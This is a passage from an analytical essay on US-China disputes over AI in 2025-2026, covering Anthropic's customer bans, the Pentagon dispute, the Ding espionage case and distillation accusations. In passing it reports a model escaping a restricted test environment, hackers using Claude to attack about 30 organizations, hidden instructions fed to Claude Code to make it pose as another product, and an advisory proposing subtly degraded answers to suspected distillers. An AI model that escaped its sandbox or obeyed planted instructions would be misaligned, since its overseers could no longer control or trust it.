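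### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. In early September 2025 it extended the ban to organizations anywhere that were more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it did not serve. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), the company argued that foreign subsidiaries could pass its technology on for military use.

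CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) quoted a lawyer who believed no other major American AI company had publicly imposed such a ban. The lawyer expected the ban to have a modest commercial effect, since many Chinese companies had already chosen domestic models. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Accepting that loss is hard to explain by commercial anxiety alone, the motive Science and Technology Daily later gave for Anthropic's policy paper. Still, a company might give up some sales to win favour in Washington.

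The foreign ministry's reply was mild. Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the details and that China opposed "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues", and he announced no countermeasure. When the US Commerce Department adopted its own ownership rule later that month, China retaliated with controls on rare earths. Beijing evidently distinguished between one company's refusal to sell its chatbot and a government ban on sales to thousands of Chinese companies.

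State media again argued for self-reliance. Liang and Hu (2025), in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, argued in Science and Technology Daily that sensible Chinese companies would not stake their future on American AI. They thought Anthropic would lose a source of practical experience as well as money, and praised Chinese companies for publishing their models openly. They left open whether Anthropic had acted out of "corporate self-awareness" or under political pressure, but warned technology companies against becoming "pawns".

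Liang and Hu supported their prediction partly with Reddit comments, which are weak evidence. The ban did give Chinese-owned companies in Singapore or London a practical reason to use Chinese models, though some would have used them anyway because the models were cheap and good.

Anthropic's language may also have driven staff away. The newsletter Asiabits reported that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist and AI researcher, left for Google DeepMind after less than a year. Yao cited Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" and its ban on Chinese subsidiaries.

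### The cyberattack report and Claude Mythos

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to help attack about 30 organizations. It assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company did not name the targets or explain how it had discovered the campaign and identified the hackers. James Corera, an Australian specialist, thought the case showed that hackers could hand large parts of their work to AI, though people still directed important steps.

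Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian again said he did not know the details. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), he called Anthropic's accusation groundless and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The ministry usually answers hacking accusations this way. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's attribution because it did not publish its evidence. Companies often withhold such evidence to protect their detection methods, so this does not mean Anthropic was wrong. Lin did not discuss what either government should do about hackers who use AI.

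On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. The model had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video, and in testing it had escaped from a restricted computer environment. Anthropic shared a limited version through a programme called Project Glasswing.

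ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* headed its account of Chinese reactions with the line "collecting protection money makes money too". The suspicion is that a company able to break into everyone's software can charge for keeping it safe. Chinese organizations also had the more practical worry that Anthropic's partners could find and repair flaws in their software early, while Anthropic's ownership rule barred Chinese companies from its services.

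There is little official Chinese comment on record from that spring about the release itself. In the weeks before Xi's visit to the United States in September, The Next Web described anxiety in China about Mythos as a cyber weapon. Chinese officials could therefore see the withheld model both as a threat and as a reason to discuss AI risks with Washington.

### Military contracts and the report about power grids

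In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Trump administration soon began calling the Defense Department the Department of War, and in January 2026 it published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. On 1 May, eight companies agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

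Zhang Aoran's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, is one of the most careful Chinese accounts of these contracts. Zhang focused more on who could refuse particular uses of the AI than on how many companies had signed. Google's agreement reportedly allowed "any lawful government purpose". It stated that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without proper human control, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Because the Pentagon had signed up several suppliers, a company that insisted on its own limits would be easy to replace.

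Zhang preferred public rules and detailed records to a company veto, which would hand some security decisions to businesses nobody had elected. The rules and records would let investigators find out after a mistaken strike which model the military had used, what it had recommended, and whether anyone had checked.

The foreign ministry was much blunter. In early March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesperson Mao Ning about claims that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about using AI to scan China's power grids, utilities and other sensitive networks for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao called the United States the main source of instability in cyberspace. She said Washington had been attacking Chinese infrastructure, and planting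 the means to disrupt it later, since before AI was available. She added that the United States "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its military and political aims, and that China had raised its concern "through multiple channels".

Mao offered no evidence for her accusation, although Lin had dismissed Anthropic's in November for lacking it. She was, however, responding to press reports about talks that the Pentagon had not announced. Both governments had grounds for their fears. A person familiar with the Pentagon's view had described the plan as a response to China's own conduct, and in 2024 American agencies had accused Chinese state hackers of preparing to disrupt power and water systems in the United States. China denies this. But once an American AI company helps to map another country's power grid, that country has a solid security reason to keep the company's products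 out of its networks, regardless of its views on American trade policy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began because Anthropic would not let its military customers use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). On 23 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company and demanded unrestricted use, but Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 5 March the Pentagon formally designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously reserved for companies from hostile countries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the ban, and Anthropic sued.

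Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation on the same day Hegseth summoned it. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that Chinese commentators had little sympathy for a company that had done so much to portray China as a threat and had now been treated like Huawei. The technology site 36Kr thought Anthropic had timed its accusation to win over the Pentagon.

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) examined articles in official and semi-official media and on social media, and found conflicting accounts of Anthropic. Some said the company had spread fear of China in Washington, while others described it as a victim whose own talk of national security had strengthened the government's claim to control its technology. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to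 North Korea, and several commentators reasoned that a government which accepted such comparisons would hardly let a private company decide how to use such a weapon. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher, said the case showed that "so-called 'national security' has become a political tool". Chinese officials had made that charge about export controls for years, and Gao applied it to Washington's treatment of an American company.

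Both descriptions can be true, since a company can help create a danger to itself. Other commentators claimed more than the evidence supports. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when a model reached certain danger thresholds, and they took this as proof that the state always overrides corporate ethics. But the promise concerned the company's own safety policy, and the timing alone does not show that the Pentagon had anything to do with the change.

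The Atlantic Council study groups its sources by theme and does not report how common each view was. It concludes that the Chinese political system was presenting the affair at home as evidence of chaos in American AI governance. That is plausible for official outlets, but the party probably didn't have to encourage the glee on social media.

In an interview with China Daily, Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, argued on more technical grounds that large language models are not predictable or robust enough to control lethal weapons or run mass surveillance. A mistake on the battlefield could kill civilians and escalate a conflict. International humanitarian law also requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to answer for their decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that chooses its own targets. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance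 reproduced the interview in *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026).

Jiang argued that if Washington punished companies that put ethics ahead of national security, commercial and military AI would become harder to tell apart, and safety reviews might become a formality. Jiang expected the Pentagon's push to encourage an arms race, and wanted the United Nations to agree on red lines and the major powers to set up channels for discussing the risks.

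Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar interviewed for the same article, was less hopeful about traditional arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is not a single weapon, and both companies and armies keep their systems secret. Sun thought states should begin with a minimum agreement on human control over the most dangerous lethal uses and build up rules that others could verify.

Jiang and Anthropic largely agreed about the reliability of the models. An official in Beijing could endorse the company's two limits without endorsing its statements about China. But Jiang and Sun were speaking to an English-language state newspaper about American conduct, and neither discussed whether the Chinese military would accept the same limits.

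### The "Terminator" warning

On 11 March Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesperson, answered a reporter's question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and the American military's use of it in Venezuela and Iran. He said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies would weaken ethical restraint in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology. He said the disaster depicted in the American film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, might then come true.

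The film reference made headlines abroad, but the ministry's position is clearer from the rest of the answer. In the bilingual text that 凤凰网 carried, Jiang Bin objected to AI "excessively" affecting decisions in war, which leaves room for AI to affect them to some degree. He opposed using a lead in AI to pursue absolute military dominance, and supported global rules with the United Nations at the centre. In the Chinese text, he said that humans must stay in charge of military AI (由人主导). The English version adds a stronger and more specific commitment, that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control".

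The ministry did not explain the difference. Foreign diplomats who want to hold China to the stronger version would be relying on wording that is not in the Chinese original.

Chinese officials had reportedly shown little interest in runaway AI at Geneva in 2024, but a Chinese military spokesperson was now warning about it in public. He was doing so to criticize the United States, however, and the warning did not commit China to any action of its own.

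The American operations made his concern less hypothetical. Zhang Aoran cited a Pentagon official's statement that Maven, a Palantir system, had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Zhang also discussed an explosion that killed at least 165 people at a school in the town of Minab, next to a military compound that appears to have been the intended target. Zhang declined to blame AI because the public evidence did not show that an AI system had played a part.

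### Arms of the state, captives or partners

Mao Ning's remarks came close to treating American AI companies as arms of the state. Critics of Anthropic in the state media could cite good evidence for this view. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped to design the chip controls, was Anthropic's head of national security by 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he told the Senate how to respond to China. But Anthropic's refusal in February is hard to explain if the companies simply serve Washington. If they do, Chinese organizations should avoid their products and treat their safety proposals as government policy in disguise.

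Jiang Tianjiao, Sun and many of the commentators in the Atlantic Council study instead described the state as coercing the companies. The business site TMTPost wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics would end up under "the wheels of power". If these writers are right, a company's promise not to build certain weapons offers China little protection, because Washington can punish the company or buy from a competitor. China would then need commitments from the American government, so Chinese scholars who thought the companies powerless had a reason to want official talks.

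Very few Chinese writers regarded the companies as possible partners on safety. The closest example in ChinaTalk's survey is in Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist website Guancha. The columnist argued that Amodei's basic fear was of powerful AI without constraints, whoever controlled it. That would explain why Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of copying its models and refused the Pentagon. The columnist wrote that the company "draws red lines in both directions". This reading fits Anthropic's behaviour in February better than the view that it merely serves Washington, but it accounts less well for a policy paper that set out how the United States could stay ahead of China in particular.

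No Chinese ministry is known to have adopted the columnist's view. In late August 2026, the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian attacked Anthropic again. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that, before any "substantive" talks on AI, the account wanted proof that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account treated American companies as a source of danger that Washington ought to regulate. This makes their safety practices a subject for negotiation, though it is far from partnership.

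### The Chinese military's own use of commercial AI

Critics of the March statements object that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is doing much the same as the Pentagon. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) call Beijing's criticism "ultimately hypocritical". They found that AI is central in recent PLA writing to what the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare (智能化). Chinese officers want AI to combine data from many sensors, coordinate crewed and uncrewed weapons, and help commanders decide faster than an enemy can.

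Commercial companies also supply AI to the PLA. Zhang Aoran cites a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, which found that state-owned defence companies and research institutes remained important but newer kinds of suppliers were winning a growing share. Zhang also mentions an October 2025 Reuters investigation into the military uses of DeepSeek. Zhang, a Fudan scholar, was willing to write in an article mainly about the Pentagon that China and the United States both wanted faster military decisions and faced the same risks of escalation and weak human control.

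Chinese AI companies have not had a public dispute with the PLA like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, and it is hard to imagine one. ChinaTalk quoted a user of a Taiwanese forum who asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell the PLA how it could use his model. For years American officials had argued that Chinese companies were untrustworthy because the law obliges them to help the state. In March, Chinese commentators made the same argument about the United States. It has some merit, but Anthropic could refuse in public and take the government to court.

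The defence ministry's warning could be right despite the charge of hypocrisy. Morris and colleagues also found frequent calls for human control in the PLA's own writing, along with a fear that repeated errors would destroy commanders' trust in the systems. This writing is meant for Chinese officers, so it is better evidence of real concern than a press conference, but it does not show how much control Chinese soldiers keep over their AI.

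Beijing has not claimed that armies should do without AI, either. On 15 June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to a summary by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). Shen asked for responsible use and better control of the risks, which the Pentagon says it also wants.

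## 2024 to October 2026: espionage prosecutions and accusations of copying models

While Chinese commentators argued about the Pentagon's contracts, Americans accused China of building its AI with stolen technology. Prosecutors charged an engineer with copying files from his American employer, and American AI companies complained that Chinese laboratories were training models on the answers their own models produced.

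### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account, and within about a year he had copied more than two thousand pages describing Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

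In November 2023 Ding pitched his product in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a firm that trains and funds Chinese start-ups. The Wire China describes the product as a networking system that could join thousands of AI chips into one machine. The American chip controls probably made the product easier to sell, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has more reason to combine weaker ones. But Ding had begun copying files five months before the controls of October 2022, so the controls did not prompt the theft.

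A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. A second indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended the theft to benefit China's government or knew that it would. They relied partly on his application to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government programme that recruits skilled people to work in China. Ding promised in the application to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

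Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, seven months after the verdict, for lack of evidence about Ding's intentions towards the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the seven theft convictions, although he thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

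On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000, according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026). Ding is appealing.

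On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and on MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the department said that a law signed in January 2023 required it to punish foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of trade secrets. The department did not need to show that Ding had worked for Beijing, so the sanctions were consistent with Chhabria's ruling. But they extended the case beyond Ding and his start-up to MiraclePlus, which has invested in many other companies.

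### What Beijing said, and researchers who go home

China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions the next day, calling them a "malicious act" and referring to the "so-called" issue of stolen trade secrets, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not name Ding, discuss what he had taken, or mention that an American judge had found no adequate proof of espionage. The ruling was good evidence for China's usual complaint that Washington turns commercial disputes into security matters, but citing it would also have drawn attention to the theft convictions, which the same judge had upheld.

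Prosecutors presented Ding's talent plan application as evidence of espionage, which may worry scientists who have stolen nothing. It also recalls an older grievance, the China Initiative's cases against scientists over undisclosed Chinese posts.

However, Ding's case is poor evidence that American suspicion drives researchers back to China. He was starting a company there about a year before his indictment, and the money and official support available to AI founders seem to have attracted him. American attitudes helped drive Yao Shunyu out of Anthropic, but he went to Google DeepMind, not to China.

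### Why distillation is disputed

Ding took files, but a laboratory can distil a rival's model without taking its code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The laboratory sends the rival's model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model on them. If the rival's model writes out its reasoning, the new model can learn how to approach a problem as well as what to answer.

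AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling another company's model is more contentious. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, describes the legal status of distillation as ambiguous and points out that American companies have used similar methods on one another. A customer who trains a competing model on the answers from a company's model may still be breaking that company's terms of service, which is ordinarily a breach of contract and not espionage.

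The accusation is more serious when a laboratory disguises itself. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, so a laboratory there can distil Claude only by getting around the company's restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had also developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

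Distillation is more useful to a laboratory that is short of chips, because it is one way to follow a proven method with less computing power. American officials can therefore see it as a way around the chip controls, and Chinese officials can see a campaign against it as another attempt to hold China back.

### From company complaints to American policy

In April 2026 the House committee published "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", a report on how China acquires the abilities of the best AI models. It linked Chinese progress to theft and to access to the American market. At about the same time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were coordinating their response to distillation.

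The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo quoted by WYSU (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. The next day the State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

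A national security adviser had named the threat behind the 2022 chip controls, and American companies had lost sales. But American companies were the first to report distillation as a threat, and officials adopted their account within about two months. This made it easy for Chinese critics to argue that the companies were using the state against their competitors.

Kratsios also argued on safety grounds that distillation could strip out the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This argument was unlikely to persuade Beijing, which requires Chinese models to uphold socialist values. He could have appealed to a worry the two governments share, that AI could spread knowledge of how to make biological weapons. A Chinese standards committee had warned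 of this in September 2025. A copied model that learned an American model's skills in biology but not its refusals to help make such weapons would be dangerous to both countries.

### Xiao Qian's reply

Xiao responded in the South China Morning Post the week of the White House memo. She objected that Washington had turned a technical question about making models cheaper into one of national security, but she did not deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models. She wrote that the beliefs in the House report were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

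Xiao's explanation was that China was catching up. In the full essay, she cites a Stanford report on the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, and argues that slowing competitors has become as important to Washington as staying ahead. She thinks export controls, advisory bodies and technical standards have drawn the leading American companies into the government's strategy. In her view, they are still businesses but also function partly "as instruments of strategic policy", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are becoming "gatekeepers" that help decide which countries can use the best AI. She expects developing countries to suffer most, since they must either depend on a few companies and accept those companies' rules or spend years building their own AI.

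The point about gatekeepers is a good one. When the makers of the best models agree on whom to keep out, an excluded customer has few alternatives, and nobody elected those companies to decide. But Xiao wrote little about how the Chinese laboratories had gained access. Even a company that welcomed customers from every country would object to thousands of fraudulent accounts. The essay also mentions American fears that distilled models could be used in cyberattacks or by armed forces, but doesn't discuss whether they are justified.

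### The ministry's July statement

In July senior American officials said they would investigate Chinese AI companies over distillation and might impose sanctions for stealing intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded on 27 July by accusing Washington of "artificial intelligence hegemonism" (人工智能霸权主义). It argued that Chinese companies could not have depended on copying, because they had released their models at nearly the same time as leading American ones, and some Chinese models were already ahead.

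The release dates are weak evidence of original work. They limit how much a laboratory could have learned from the newest American model, but it could still have distilled earlier ones, and it can add distilled examples late in training. Leading in some tasks is better evidence, since imitation alone seldom produces a model that beats the one it imitates. The ministry mentioned front-end coding, which is writing the parts of websites and apps that users see, but a company that leads in it could still have distilled an American model to improve other skills.

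The ministry also pointed to opposition inside the United States, where nearly 200 start-ups had asked the government not to cut off access to open Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download. Their appeal shows that a ban would hurt some American businesses, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories broke the rules.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, published the most detailed official accusation so far. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

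The agencies said some of the companies had got access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide where they come from. Others had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, automatic systems switched to another. MiniMax had allegedly fed hidden instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make it act as if it were a MiniMax product.

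The agencies also listed the models that particular companies had targeted. They alleged that Moonshot, for example, had used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. They said DeepSeek had used American models to train V3 and R1, and called its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of the distilled data.

The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could work, but it gives Chinese developers a sound reason to distrust American models. A developer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller, with no intention of copying it, might receive deliberately worse answers without knowing it.

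### How good the American evidence was

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a Global Times report (Chen and Li, 2026), overstated its case in asserting that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies named companies, models, periods and methods, and anyone with records could challenge those details. But their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not include the records behind the claims or explain how the agencies obtained them. Intelligence agencies often withhold such material, which leaves outsiders to decide how far to trust them.

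Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 appeared that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but then their end date is wrong. They also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models they said Moonshot had distilled. OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download and adapt, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without evading any restriction.

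These mistakes do not make the whole accusation false. Anthropic's February disclosure supports the claim of large-scale access by disguised accounts, and Anthropic can see the traffic on its own systems. But it has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the agencies may have relied on the same company data, in which case the two sources are not independent.

The agencies had weaker evidence for calling distillation the "core" of how the Chinese companies develop AI, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so the billions obtained through distillation are a small share. A small number of well-chosen examples can still improve a model a great deal, especially at reasoning, but the number of tokens isn't enough to determine how much. Researchers would need to train similar models with and without the distilled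 data to measure that.

The agencies also thought the Chinese government "likely" knew about the distillation. By September it almost certainly did, since American companies and the White House had been complaining publicly for months. But the agencies did not allege that Beijing had ordered the distillation. Liu Wei, of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security and forces a link between companies and the Chinese state. His criticism was reasonable, given the evidence the agencies published about the state's role. Judge Chhabria had rejected a similar link in Ding's case less than three weeks earlier.

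### The commerce ministry's four claims

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied first, on 9 September. She attributed China's progress in AI to "self-reliance and independent advancement" as well as open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Stan (2026) observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about particular companies. The accusation was awkward for a government that had held up DeepSeek as proof that China could innovate under a blockade, because if R1 had learned partly from American models, it had needed more than Chinese ingenuity and the American chips bought before the ban.

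The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer the same day, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and made four further claims.

The ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral practice. The evidence supports this description of the technique, and the American agencies themselves called distillation "legitimate and useful". But the ministry did not answer the accusation itself, which was that Chinese companies had used resellers and shared subscriptions to reach models that were closed to them. The ministry also called the accusations groundless, which is consistent with its defence of distillation only if it meant that the companies had distilled American models without doing anything wrong, and it did not say so.

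The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, but it named none of them. Even if the claim is right, the comparison is imperfect, because Chinese companies publish their open models for others to download and American developers don't need false identities to use them. The charge would be fair against an American company that distils a competitor's closed model while demanding sanctions on Chinese companies for doing the same. Xiao said that American firms have used such methods on one another, which suggests that this may have happened, but she gave no examples.

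The ministry had a stronger example two days later, on 11 September, when it responded to remarks by Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA. Ellis had reportedly described Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies as legitimate targets for espionage. In a statement carried by Xinhua, the ministry pointed out that a 2014 presidential directive forbids American intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, and that a 2022 executive order confirmed the ban. The CIA could stay within those rules if it spied on Chinese AI companies to learn about weapons, but Ellis had reportedly spoken of an economic threat as well as a military one. The United States can hardly expect China to accept that stealing AI secrets is wrong in principle if a senior American official defends spying on Chinese AI companies on economic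 grounds.

The third claim was that Washington wanted to keep a monopoly in computing power and data. American officials were open about wanting to stay ahead. The three agencies warned that distillation was "threatening U.S. technological leadership", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won in AI. Global Times also cited a Financial Times report that Washington had temporarily used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. That restriction supports the ministry's complaint better than the advisory does, because it was aimed at foreign users in general.

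But "monopoly" exaggerates what Washington has achieved. Global Times boasted in the same article that four of the world's five most-used models in the first week of September were Chinese. The figures came from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, so they leave out the many customers who deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, Chinese companies evidently had plenty of users.

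The ministry also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed on. Such an offer is easy to make, and the ministry paired it with a threat of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. But in October, after the United States had taken further action, the ministry again asked to use the dialogue. Beijing was apparently willing to negotiate over distillation, whereas American officials had refused to discuss technology protection at the Geneva talks in 2024.

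Officials could use such talks to address the parts of the dispute separately. They are unlikely to agree about who deserves to lead in AI, but they might agree that companies should not use fraudulent accounts, or that a laboratory that trains on another model's answers should test whether its own model still refuses dangerous requests.

### The federal ban on DeepSeek

On 19 October, the day of the sanctions over Ding's theft, the Department of Homeland Security published an order against DeepSeek. The order required 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' applications built on its technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). There is no public evidence that any of these agencies had been using DeepSeek. The order may matter more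 to American contractors that had built products on DeepSeek's open models.

The department cited the risk that sensitive government information would reach China. Anything typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to the company, but an agency could run an open DeepSeek model on its own computers and send nothing to China. The department banned both uses. It might have had other reasons to distrust a model running on American machines, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes, but it had not specified the threats, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026).

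The order was originally dated 24 July, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026), so American officials had decided on it more than six weeks before the advisory on distillation. But because they published it on the same day as the sanctions, it looked to Beijing like part of a single campaign.

The commerce ministry responded to both measures on 20 October. It described the order as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies", although the department had named only DeepSeek, and called the order a typical case of overstretching national security. Mao Ning made the same charge. The ministry and Mao promised to protect Chinese companies but announced no specific retaliation.

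The charge is less convincing here than against the chip controls. The American government was deciding what software its own employees could use, and private companies could still use DeepSeek. China had gone further when it restricted Micron's memory chips, and years earlier it had ordered its public institutions to remove foreign computer equipment.

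## 2025 to October 2026: China puts its own AI under security controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed security controls on exports of Chinese AI, four days before it condemned the American order against DeepSeek. Before the proposal, Chinese authorities had already blocked an American company's purchase of an AI start-up founded in China. They had also reportedly told AI researchers to avoid the United States and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

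### Travel advice and spy warnings

At the end of February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, and that Washington might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018. People who travelled anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

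The government published no such rule, and the informal guidance is known only from press reports. China has long required many officials and managers of state companies to hand in their passports. The reports suggest that the authorities were starting to treat staff at private AI laboratories similarly. The United States has no close equivalent, although since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories.

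The Ministry of State Security, by contrast, issues its warnings publicly, through its WeChat account. In July 2025, shortly before regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20, it warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain planted backdoors. In August it warned about "data poisoning", the corruption of a model by adding false material to its training data. It has also described a case in which an employee processed internal files with an open-source AI tool on a computer that anyone could reach over the internet without a password, and users at foreign addresses downloaded the files.

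These notices are official advice and create no new legal duties. The last case mainly concerned a missing password, and a government with no dispute with Washington would have had reason to issue the same warning.

### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks, attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Guangzhou magazine South Reviews, recounts what followed. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries had begun to investigate. In April 2026 the office in China's planning agency that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.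 In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

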